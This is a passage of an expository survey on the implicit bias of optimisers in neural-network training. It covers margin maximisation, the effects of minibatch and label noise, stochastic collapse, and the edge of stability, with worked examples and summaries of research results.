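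Razin and Cohen confirmed the effect experimentally with ordinary training, for larger matrices and for slightly different observations. This table is unusual because it has no exact rank-1 completion, so gradient descent can only approach rank 1 as the missing entry grows towards infinity. But a norm that explained gradient descent in general would have to explain this case too. Rank explains it better than any norm does, although this doesn't show that rank is the right measure for networks with non-linear activations.

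### The widest margin

Classification differs from fitting numbers because the loss never reaches zero. Consider a linear classifier that labels an input x by the sign of w·x, with labels y of +1 or −1 and the cross-entropy loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Suppose the training data are separable, meaning some w classifies every example correctly. Doubling that w lowers the loss without changing any predicted label, so the weights grow forever and only their direction affects the predicted labels. Many directions separate the data, and the loss can approach zero along any of them.

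Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. One of their illustrations has positive examples at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) and negative ones at the mirror-image points. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) both classify all four correctly, with margins of 0.5 and 1.41 respectively, and gradient descent converges to (1, 1). The two classifiers label some new inputs differently, such as (1, −2), which is positive under (1, 0) and negative under (1, 1).

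The theorem states that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the smallest w that gives y w·x ≥ 1 on every training example, and the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The reason lies in how the gradient weights the examples. Each one contributes in proportion to roughly exp(−y w·x), so examples near the boundary contribute more. If two examples have scores y w·x of 1 and 2, the nearer one counts 2.7 times as much. Once the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20 and the nearer example counts about 22,000 times as much. Late in training, practically every step is a combination of the examples nearest to the boundary, and these determine the direction with the widest margin.

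The result holds from any starting point, unlike in the least-squares problem, because the weights grow until their initial values are negligible. It also holds for any sufficiently small step size.

Convergence to the limiting direction is very slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, while the distance between the current direction and the limiting one usually falls only like 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Two runs can therefore both have negligible loss but noticeably different directions. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear model with exponential loss converges much faster, like log t/√t, if the step size grows to compensate for the vanishing gradient. They also showed that the limit depends on the loss function, and that losses whose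 penalty on well-classified examples shrinks too slowly do not lead to the widest margin.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives some of their measurements. The held-out set is the validation images.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
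| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory explains this for linear models. As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones, and the loss on the misclassified examples rises without limit. A developer who stopped training when the validation loss began to rise would have had a less accurate classifier.

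The figures give less support to the idea that a widening margin improves accuracy. Nearly all the improvement came before epoch 400, when the network still misclassified some training images. Over the next 3,600 epochs the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The theorem also doesn't cover a network whose layers all train together. The link is firmer for linear classifiers. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard bounds on the error for new data get tighter as the margin widens, so the theorem helps explain why gradient descent generalises in that setting.

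### Margins in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, written cᴸ. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, and L is its number of layers. As in the linear case, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing any label. To compare different directions, Lyu and Li use the normalised margin

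γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) / ‖θ‖ᴸ

where f is the network's output. They proved that once the training loss falls below a threshold low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The smoothed and exact versions converge to the same value as training continues.

For deep networks, the result is weaker than in the linear case because it narrows down the possible solutions without identifying the one that training finds. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights settle into satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. The best solution must satisfy these conditions, much as the gradient must be zero at a minimum, but other solutions can satisfy them too. For a linear classifier, only the solution with the widest margin does. In a deep network, there may be many such solutions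 with different margins, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent does not reach the widest margin.

Their experiments on MNIST suggest that ordinary training completes little of this process. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin of a convolutional network was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. They also found that longer training made the networks noticeably more robust, meaning that it took a larger change to an image to alter its predicted label.

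The theorem applies only after the network classifies every training example correctly. Language models don't reach that point in pretraining, because the same text can continue in different ways and no model can predict every next token. The result for ReLU networks also assumes infinitely small steps, while the version with finite steps requires a smoother activation. And a preference among weights doesn't translate simply into a preference among functions. Soudry and colleagues observe that non-linear networks have many equivalent widest-margin solutions, so they expect further biases to determine which one training finds.

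### Adam and Muon

Developers rarely train large language models with plain gradient descent. They mostly use Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, introduced in 2024, works on each weight matrix as a whole, replacing the gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but singular values all equal to 1.

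These methods are related to gradient descent through steepest descent, which takes whichever step of a given size lowers the loss fastest. The best step depends on how size is measured. Using ordinary length gives gradient descent. If size means the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount, and Adam does something similar. Muon uses the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. In linear classification, each version of steepest descent leads to the widest margin under its own measure of size.

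Soudry and colleagues had already noticed that Adam reached a different separator from gradient descent when they multiplied the second coordinate of their data by 20. This scaling changes the positive examples named above to (0.5, 30) and (1.5, 10). For these and their mirror images, the separator with the widest margin in ordinary length has the direction (0.15, 1), while the separator with the widest margin under a limit on the largest weight has the direction (1, 1). The first labels the new input (10, −3) negative, and the second labels it positive.

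*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends these results from linear models to the kind of deep network that Lyu and Li studied, if the activation is smooth. If Adam's weights settle into a direction, that direction satisfies the KKT conditions for the widest margin when the size of the weights is measured by the largest absolute weight. For Muon, size is measured by the largest spectral norm of any layer. In the experiments, the margin that training maximises also depended on the optimiser. The proofs assume infinitely small steps, a learning rate that decays over time, and weights that settle into a direction with a positive margin.

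Gronich and Vardi also leave out the small constant that Adam, in practice, adds to the number it divides by to avoid dividing by zero. Wang and colleagues showed in 2021 that a version of Adam with this constant, but without momentum, favours the same margin as gradient descent. As training continues, the gradients shrink towards zero until the constant dominates the division, and from then on the method rescales every gradient by the same amount. Gronich and Vardi omit the constant because real runs usually stop long before it dominates.

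Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, found that the same thing happens to Muon. Calculating Muon's step exactly takes a lot of compute, so the usual implementation divides the gradient matrix G by its length plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. When G is much smaller than 10⁻⁷, this amounts to multiplying G by a fixed number, because each application of the polynomial multiplies a tiny singular value by 3.4445, or about 485 after all five. Muon then becomes gradient descent with a larger learning rate. Wu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained this way on separable data converges to the same direction as under gradient descent.

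Removing the constant doesn't restore the spectral margin. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the data consist of a single matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent favours a weight matrix whose diagonal entries have the ratio 2 to 1, and exact Muon favours 1 to 1. With no constant and one application of a simpler, cubic polynomial, the ratio is about 1.57 to 1. They also proved that the cubic version recovers the spectral margin if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of the training time.

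The theorem does not establish that Muon and gradient descent find the same solutions in practice. For the logistic loss and the default constant, it requires a learning rate of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ when the training inputs have length 1. This condition is sufficient, so the result may hold more widely, but the rate is far below those used in ordinary training. The exact and approximate analyses describe different limits, and a real run may stop before either describes it well. Processing examples in batches instead of all at once can also change which solution Adam tends to find, as Baek and colleagues showed in 2025 work cited by Gronich and Vardi.

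### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

If optimisers reach different solutions, one could choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it finds. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have judged optimisers too much by speed. Speed is all that distinguishes optimisers in a convex problem with one minimum, but in a neural network the optimiser also affects which functions training can reach, so training may be unable to find a function that the architecture can represent.

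Their main example concerns forgetting. They trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order, using the same starting weights for every optimiser. At the end, networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changes to different weights interact, did better across the three tasks than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam. The Shampoo networks' hidden layers also used fewer dimensions to represent the images. In a second experiment, networks learned the digits two at a time. A network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, whereas one trained with Shampoo still recognised some of the earlier digits.

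This evidence suggests that the optimiser matters, but it doesn't isolate the optimiser's effect on which equal-loss solution training finds. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training on each task according to test error, without matching the training losses. They describe the examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. Comparing optimisers at matched loss is a stricter test of whether they lead to different behaviour.

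Another of their examples shows how closely optimisers and parametrisations are related. Powerpropagation, an existing method, raises each weight to a power before using it, which makes small weights hard to move and leads to sparse networks. Pascanu and colleagues point out that one can instead keep the network unchanged and multiply each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size. The calculation above gives the same result for squared weights, because each weight moves at a speed proportional to its size.

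Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the preference need not be put into the optimiser if a change of parametrisation can do the same job. They reply that some preferences may be easier to express in one form than the other. Someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture but can still change the optimiser. A second objection is that models should learn useful structure from data instead of from preferences that researchers design by hand. Pascanu and colleagues answer that every training method already favours some solutions, so it is better to understand these preferences and choose them deliberately.

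### Problems that no regulariser explains

Most of the results so far identify a quantity, such as length or margin, that gradient descent implicitly optimises. In *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020) studied convex problems, where SGD provably does well on new data, to test whether some such quantity explains every case.

They began with a function of two weights that has a flat valley of minima, made up of all the points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0. The nearest minimum to the origin is (0, 1). The function is

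f(w) = ½ min over a ≥ 0 of (d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²), where d = (w₁ − a, w₂ − 1)

The loss is the squared distance to the valley, except that the cross term d₁d₂ tilts the slope. At the origin, the downhill direction is (0.5, 1), so gradient descent drifts right as it moves up towards the valley. After a while the tilt disappears and the path goes straight up. With very small steps, it ends at about (0.19, 1) instead of the nearest minimum. The least-squares proof doesn't apply because some of the steps have a component along the valley.

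On the simpler function ½(w₂ − 1)², gradient descent from the origin goes straight to (0, 1), whereas on the tilted function it reaches (0.19, 1). Both points minimise both functions. If gradient descent always reached the minimum with the smallest penalty, the two points would have equal penalties, because each was reached when the other was also a minimum. But a strongly convex penalty, such as squared length, is always lower halfway between two points with equal penalties. The halfway point also minimises both functions, so neither of the points reached would have the smallest penalty. No strongly convex penalty can therefore explain both results.

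Dauber and colleagues rotated and adjusted the tilted function to extend the argument to every fixed regulariser except trivial and pathological ones. For each of these regularisers, there is a problem in which SGD ends at a solution with a strictly larger penalty than some alternative whose loss is no higher.

Dauber and colleagues found counterexamples even to the much weaker claim that each data distribution has its own regulariser. These apply when the number of weights is at least comparable with the number of training examples. In one problem, whatever the regulariser, there is a probability of at least 1 in 10 over the choice of training examples that a great many solutions match SGD's in both training loss and penalty. This set is so large that knowing a solution belongs to it wouldn't guarantee good performance on new data without further facts about the problem. SGD's own solution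 still performs well, so the regulariser can't fully explain its success.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and they don't contradict the theorems about least squares or separable data, which concern particular kinds of problem. They also don't extend to problems with many more examples than weights, where keeping the weights within a fixed distance of the origin is enough to ensure good performance on new data. But they are evidence against there being a single quantity that SGD minimises on every problem, and Razin and Cohen's matrix is similar evidence from a much more natural setting. An implicit bias can be real and predictable, as the drift to (0.19, 1) is, without being equivalent to any penalty added to the loss.

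## What the randomness of SGD adds

The results so far mostly concern full gradient descent with tiny steps, whereas SGD takes larger steps on minibatches. If the steps were infinitely small, the differences between minibatches would average out and SGD would follow the same path as full gradient descent. With ordinary step sizes, these differences don't average out completely, and the remainder acts like an extra term in the loss.

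### The effect of a finite step

Gradient flow is the path that the weights would follow if they moved downhill continuously. Over a time η, it changes them by

−η ∇L + (η²/2) H∇L

plus smaller terms of order η³. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and the term containing it arises because the gradient changes along the way. A step of gradient descent ignores this change and moves the weights by −η∇L, so it misses the continuous path by (η²/2) H∇L.

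Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a modified loss whose gradient flow matches the actual steps more closely. They found

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

The gradient of the added term is (η/2) H∇L. Following it downhill for time η moves the weights by −(η²/2) H∇L, which cancels the discrepancy and leaves an error of order η³. For example, with the loss ½w², a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at w = 1, one step of gradient descent reaches 0.9. In time 0.1, gradient flow reaches 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified one.

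The added term penalises places where the loss is steep. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the modified loss has the same global minima as the original. But it changes the path training takes, which can lead to a different minimum when there are many. Barrett and Dherin saw this in a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, where larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller weights.

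For such a network the effect has an exact form. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, show that each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by

1 − η²g²

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product w₁w₂. Gradient flow would keep w₁² − w₂² constant, whereas finite steps shrink it and bring the two weights closer in size. In full gradient descent the shrinking soon stops, because g goes to zero as the network fits the data. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², a learning rate of 0.1 and a start at (2, 0), the difference falls only from 4 to about 3.94.

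### Averaging over minibatches

In SGD, the same calculation applies to the loss on each minibatch. Averaging the penalty over random minibatches gives

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) E‖∇L(θ; B)‖²

where E stands for the average. If a minibatch contains b independent examples, then

E‖∇L(θ; B)‖² = ‖∇L(θ)‖² + V/b

where V is the average squared distance between a single example's gradient and the mean gradient. The term ‖∇L‖² is already present in full gradient descent, and V/b is the contribution of the noise. It shrinks as the batch grows because the deviations of separate examples partly cancel. If a weight's gradient is 3 on half the examples and −3 on the other half, the mean gradient is zero and V is 9. The noise contributes 9 with one example per batch and 0.25 with 36.

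Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a version of this for the usual practice of going through the data once per epoch in random order. The noise term then has an extra factor of (N − b)/(N − 1), where N is the number of training examples, so it disappears for the full batch. Their theorem describes the average of the final weights over all possible orders of the minibatches and gives little information about any single run. It also requires the learning rate multiplied by the number of minibatches per epoch to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. At the best learning rate in their main experiment, this product was about 24.

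The modified loss still predicted the outcome of that experiment well. Smith and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs. Without the penalty, test accuracy was best at a learning rate of 1/64, which was 16 times the rate that gave the best training accuracy. When they used a much smaller learning rate and added the penalty to the loss explicitly, test accuracy rose, and the best coefficient was also 1/64. In another test, they took 16 small steps on each minibatch instead of one large step, which weakens the penalty but leaves the choice of minibatches just as random. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. This suggests that noise helps through its interaction with the step size, at least in these networks. However, none of the comparisons held the training loss fixed.

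How the penalty affects the final solution depends on whether the network can fit every training example. At a perfect fit, every example's gradient is zero, so V is zero and all perfect fits have the same modified loss. Noise can then influence the solution only before training reaches a perfect fit. If the labels contain randomness that the network can't predict, as in language model pretraining, V stays positive at the minima and usually differs between them. SGD can then keep moving after the loss has stopped falling.

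### Learning the identity

The simplest demonstration of this movement is a network that learns to return its own input. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a linear residual network, in which each layer adds a learned correction to its input. Setting every correction to zero solves the task, and so does any pair of layers in which the second undoes the first.

With a single number as input, the network outputs w₁w₂x, where each w is 1 plus a correction. The label is y = x + ε, where x and the noise ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the loss (y − w₁w₂x)², the population loss is

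(w₁w₂ − 1)² + 1

Its minima are all the points on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and they all compute the same function. On this curve the network's error is exactly ε, so the gradient for one example has the entries −2εxw₂ and −2εxw₁. Since ε²x² averages 1 and w₂ = 1/w₁, the expected squared gradient is

4 (w₁² + 1/w₁²)

This is 17 at w₁ = 2, and its minimum is 8, at w₁ = 1 and w₁ = −1. In the experiments, runs dropped quickly onto the curve and then drifted slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where they started.

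The exact formula for w₁² − w₂² gives the speed of the drift. On the curve, g is −2εx, and its square keeps averaging 4 because each new example brings new noise. At the learning rate Arditi and colleagues used, 0.01 with one example per step, the difference shrinks by an average of 0.04% per step and takes about 1,700 steps to halve. The error in the product w₁w₂ shrinks by several per cent per step, so the runs reach the curve long before they settle at a point on it.

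When the input has many dimensions, each layer is a matrix and the label noise can be stronger in some directions than in others. In a direction where the noise has variance λ and the first layer stretches its input by a factor a, the second layer must shrink it by the same factor. That direction then adds an amount proportional to

a² + λ/a²

to the penalty. The minimum is at a = λ^(1/4), so a direction with 16 times the noise variance should have twice the stretch. The reason is that the gradient of the first layer contains the label noise multiplied by the second layer's weights. Making those weights small in the noisiest directions keeps this gradient small, and the first layer has to compensate. Only the amount of stretching matters to the penalty, so the first layer can also rotate its input arbitrarily if the second layer rotates it back. In deeper networks, only the first and last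 layers should depend on the noise in this way, while those between them should rotate the signal and scale it equally in all directions.

Trained networks matched these predictions closely. Arditi and colleagues used 16 dimensions, with noise variances spanning a factor of 100, and did ten runs for each of nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. The predicted matrix W₁ᵀW₁, which records the stretching, had an average relative error between 0.5% and 4.8%. Predicting that the layers leave their input unchanged would have given an error of 58.5%. Adding weight decay, an explicit penalty on the size of the corrections, pulled the stretch factors towards 1, but under the theory, no finite amount of it makes the corrections zero when the noise is uneven.

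Changing the parametrisation did make the corrections vanish. Arditi and colleagues wrote each one as a product of two trainable matrices, AB, which leaves the set of possible functions the same. The gradient for each matrix then contains the other, so when both are zero, every example's gradient for them is zero whatever the noise. The table gives the size of the corrections after training, relative to the input and summed over two layers. It includes networks with ReLU activations, which the theory doesn't cover.

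| Form of each correction | Even noise | Uneven noise |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix, linear | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| One matrix, ReLU | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Two factors, linear | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Two factors, ReLU | 0.003 | 0.003 |

All these networks computed the identity with an average error below 1%. Noise and parametrisation together decided how they did it.

The theory finds the minima of the modified loss (which Arditi and colleagues call the entropic loss, following 2025 work by Ziyin and colleagues) but doesn't prove that SGD converges to them. In one set of experiments, where the directions in which the inputs varied most lay at 45 degrees to the noisiest directions of the labels, the learned stretching differed noticeably from the theory's prediction. The gap remained at smaller learning rates, and Arditi and colleagues don't identify its cause. They used plain SGD with a constant learning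 rate, so the results may not carry over to Adam or to the learning-rate schedules used for large models.

### Small fluctuations and flat solutions

A solution with small gradient noise isn't always flat, although people often describe SGD as seeking flat minima. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) calculated the minima of the same modified loss for linear networks of any depth. They measured sharpness as the sum of the curvatures in all directions, not the largest curvature. They found that every minimum of the modified loss has the same sharpness, whereas the original loss has minima of every sharpness above a certain value.

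If the label noise is equally strong in every output, that sharpness is the lowest possible. Otherwise it is higher, with no upper limit. For a two-layer network that learns the identity in two dimensions, with noise variances of 1.99 and 0.01, Xu and colleagues' formula gives about three times the minimum. They also found that more uneven noise led to sharper solutions in four kinds of non-linear model, including a transformer. Switching from SGD to full gradient descent stopped the drift towards sharpness. These results undermine explanations that assume SGD favours flat solutions, though whether flat solutions generalise better is a separate question.

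### When only the weights change

In the identity task, noise can't alter the function that training finds. The inputs cover every direction, and only the identity minimises the population loss, so the drift only changes how the layers combine to produce the identity. This is consistent with evidence that noise matters little in one-pass training, where every step uses new data.

Such a change still matters to anyone who tries to understand a network from its weights. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) trained networks on a function that depends on only some of the inputs. Full gradient descent and SGD started from the same weights and reached similar losses. But SGD with small batches shrank the first layer's weights on the irrelevant inputs towards zero, so that layer showed which inputs mattered. Networks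 trained with full gradient descent also learned to ignore those inputs, but often in later layers. For a simple kind of network with two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, Beneventano and colleagues bound the chance that the first layer alone screens them all out below 1 in 1,000.

They divide training into two phases. In the first, the loss falls over a number of steps proportional to 1/η. In the second, the first layer's weights shrink, which in a two-layer network takes a number of steps proportional to b/η². Halving the learning rate doubles the first phase and quadruples the second, so a run that stops when the loss levels off may show little of the effect.

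Neither phase affects weights on inputs that are always zero in training, such as the blank corner pixels of MNIST digits. Their gradient is always zero, so they keep their starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. A mark in the corner of a new image could therefore change the output in a way that depends only on the random start.

With a finite training set, the minima of the training loss usually include different functions, so drifting along them can change the model's predictions on new inputs. Drift can also change predictions when two functions share the lowest population loss but differ on off-distribution inputs, as the shape and grass classifiers do. In the identity task, all the minima compute the same function.

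### Noisy labels

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied a case in which noise moves the weights between perfect fits. They train with squared loss and add fresh random noise to the labels at every step. Near any solution that fits the original labels, they find that training acts as though the loss contained a penalty proportional to

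Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖²

where f is the network's output and the gradient is with respect to the weights. The modified loss gives the same answer. At a perfect fit, the only error on an example is the noise added to its label, so the example's gradient is that noise multiplied by ∇f. The result holds for any width, depth and activation function. In three simple settings, including ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input, Blanc and colleagues show that the penalty drives the network towards simpler functions.

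For squared loss at a perfect fit, the penalty is also proportional to the sum of the curvatures of the training loss. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, credit Blanc's group and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) with proving that label noise regularises this sum. They also describe a framework by Li, Wang and Arora (2022) that tracks the slow drift by projecting SGD's path onto the set of minima.

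The earlier two-weight problem, with input (1, 2), target 5 and wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², shows how much label noise can change a prediction. Blanc and colleagues' penalty is then 4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²). For given values of w₁ and w₂, it is smallest when one of each pair u and v is zero, which leaves

4|w₁| + 16|w₂|

Among the perfect fits, this quantity is 40 at (0, 2.5), 36 at (1, 2) and 20 at (5, 0), which is the minimum. Label noise therefore favours (5, 0), while gradient descent from tiny starting weights approaches (0, 2.5). Both fits are sparse, but they use different inputs. On the new input (2, −1), (5, 0) predicts 10 and (0, 2.5) predicts −2.5. The parametrisation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the noise.

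### Sparser solutions from minibatch noise

Without added label noise, minibatch noise dies out as SGD approaches a perfect fit. It can still affect which fit SGD reaches. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed the same parametrisation, with many weights and more than one training example. They proved that SGD from starting sizes αᵢ selects the fit that full gradient descent would have reached from the smaller starting sizes

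αᵢ exp(−2η sᵢ ∫ L dt)

where sᵢ is the average squared value of input i in the training data, and the integral adds up the training loss over the whole run. The longer the loss stays high, the stronger the bias towards sparse fits. If the exponential is 0.1, a run that starts at 0.1 ends as if it had started at 0.01.

Pesme and colleagues tested this on problems with 40 examples and 100 weights, of which only five were non-zero in the true rule. SGD had a lower validation loss than full gradient descent across a range of starting weight sizes. A bias towards sparse fits helps when the true rule is sparse, but it could hurt when the rule depends a little on every input. The proof treats SGD as a continuous random process, assumes a small enough learning rate, and holds with high probability over the noise.

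### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also pull a network towards a simpler one with a higher training loss. Chen and colleagues call this stochastic collapse. It relies on settings of the weights that SGD cannot leave. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they get identical gradients on every minibatch, so they stay identical. A neuron whose weights and bias are all zero stays at zero if its activation function maps zero to zero, as most do. In both cases, the layer effectively has one fewer neuron.

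Near such a setting, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, and noise of this kind tends to reduce that distance. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The number's average over all possible runs stays constant, but only because of rare runs with many increases. One step of each kind multiplies the number by 0.75, so after ten of each it has fallen to about 6% of its starting value.

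This pull can outweigh the slope of the loss. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a single weight θ has the loss ¼(θ² − 1)², which is zero at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and has a local maximum at θ = 0. When the noise is proportional to θ with a strength above √2, the weight collapses to zero and stays there, with a loss of 0.25. The noise can therefore lead training to a higher-loss point, as well as affect which equal-loss solution it finds. The same mechanism stops a linear network trained on noisy examples from learning patterns whose strength is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate. That can improve generalisation if the weak patterns are mostly noise, but the network also misses any that are real.

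Chen and colleagues found signs of collapse in ordinary image classifiers. After long training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct ones. Although the training loss had levelled off by 10,000 steps, networks that stayed at a high learning rate for longer before switching to a lower one ended with higher test accuracy and fewer distinct neurons. This fits the theory but doesn't show that collapse improved accuracy, because a longer period at a high learning rate may change other things too. The mathematical conditions for collapse apply to a continuous approximation of SGD, and extending them to its actual steps remains an open problem.

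*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) proves a related result for extremely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups in P different ways, the neurons' incoming weights and biases end up pointing in at most 2P − 1 directions, however many neurons there are. Here the function is simple as well as the weights, because its flat pieces meet along a limited number of boundaries. But the theorem concerns SGD with weight decay and extra Gaussian noise, in the limit where that noise becomes very weak, so part of the selection may come from the weight decay, which is an explicit penalty.

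### Designing the bias

Aladrah and colleagues turn the problem around and choose a parametrisation so that noise will favour a particular kind of solution. To get weights near −1 or +1, they write each weight as

w = ½ v (3u² − v² + 3)

Under suitable conditions, random steps drive u towards zero. The points u = 0, v = ±1 then give w = ±1, and SGD can't leave them, because the derivatives of w with respect to u and v are both zero there. The noise therefore affects the function, since w determines the predictions. Aladrah and colleagues tested this method by recovering the interactions in a simple model of magnetism from its energies. The method performed about as well as a tuned explicit penalty with the same purpose. They calculate how strongly training favours each value of w by assuming that w settles much faster than the noise-driven drift. This is plausible when the learning rate is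 small, but they do not prove it in general.

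## Whether flat solutions generalise better

A popular explanation of why SGD's solutions work well on new data is that SGD tends to find flat solutions, and flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones. If both claims are true, and flatness itself causes the better generalisation, then this tendency explains why training usually finds a good solution among the many with equal loss.

### The stability limit

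The simplest reason to expect a preference for flatness is the size of the steps. Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηS) x

If S is greater than 2/η, the bracket is below −1, and each step jumps over the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 19, the distance to the minimum shrinks to 0.5% of its starting value in 50 steps, and at 21 it grows 117-fold. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a solution whose sharpness is above 2/η, however low the loss is there.

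The limit rules out some solutions, but it doesn't favour the flattest of those that remain. Sharpness tends to rise to the limit during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks during full gradient descent. It generally kept rising while it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. With steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, the sharpness of a VGG network on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

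With ordinary steps, the sharpness levelled off at about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again. So larger steps lead to flatter solutions only because they limit how far the sharpness rises during training.

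*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training does not diverge at this limit, using an argument that Damian and others published in 2023. Suppose the curvature along x depends on another weight y, so that the loss contains the term ½S(y)x². The gradient with respect to y then contains ½S′(y)x². As x oscillates, x² is positive on both sides, so this term pushes y towards lower curvature at every step, and larger oscillations push it harder. Once the curvature falls below 2/η, the oscillations shrink.

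Cohen and colleagues used this argument to derive an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, which accurately predicted long training runs of several kinds of network. They also found that Barrett and Dherin's modified loss, which penalises steep gradients, fails at the edge of stability. The cause of progressive sharpening is still unknown.

SGD with minibatches has a similar limit. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's gradient. The average, which they call batch sharpness, settles at about 2/η. The sharpness of the full training loss settles lower, especially with smaller batches. The difference can be small. In one experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) with a limit of 200, the full-loss sharpness was about 200 with batches of 100 and 208 with full gradient descent.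 Xu and colleagues showed that in linear networks, uneven label noise can also make SGD drift towards sharper solutions.

### From flat weights to smooth functions

A limit on sharpness can affect predictions only if it restricts the function. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved that it does in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. The graph of such a network is made of straight pieces that meet at kinks. If the network fits every training example and SGD can stay stably at the solution, then

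Σ |change in slope| · g(x) ≤ 1/η − ½

where the sum is over the kinks and x is the position of each kink. The factor g(x) is largest near the middle of the training inputs. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 9.5 to 1.5, so only smoother functions remain.

In one experiment, Mulayoff and colleagues tripled the learning rate when a run had nearly reached a minimum. The loss jumped, and the run ended at a smoother function that also fit the training data perfectly. The learning rate therefore affected which equal-loss solution training found. But g(x) is zero outside the range of the training data, so the theorem doesn't restrict the function there. A smoother function also generalises better only if the true relationship is smooth.

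### The case for flatness

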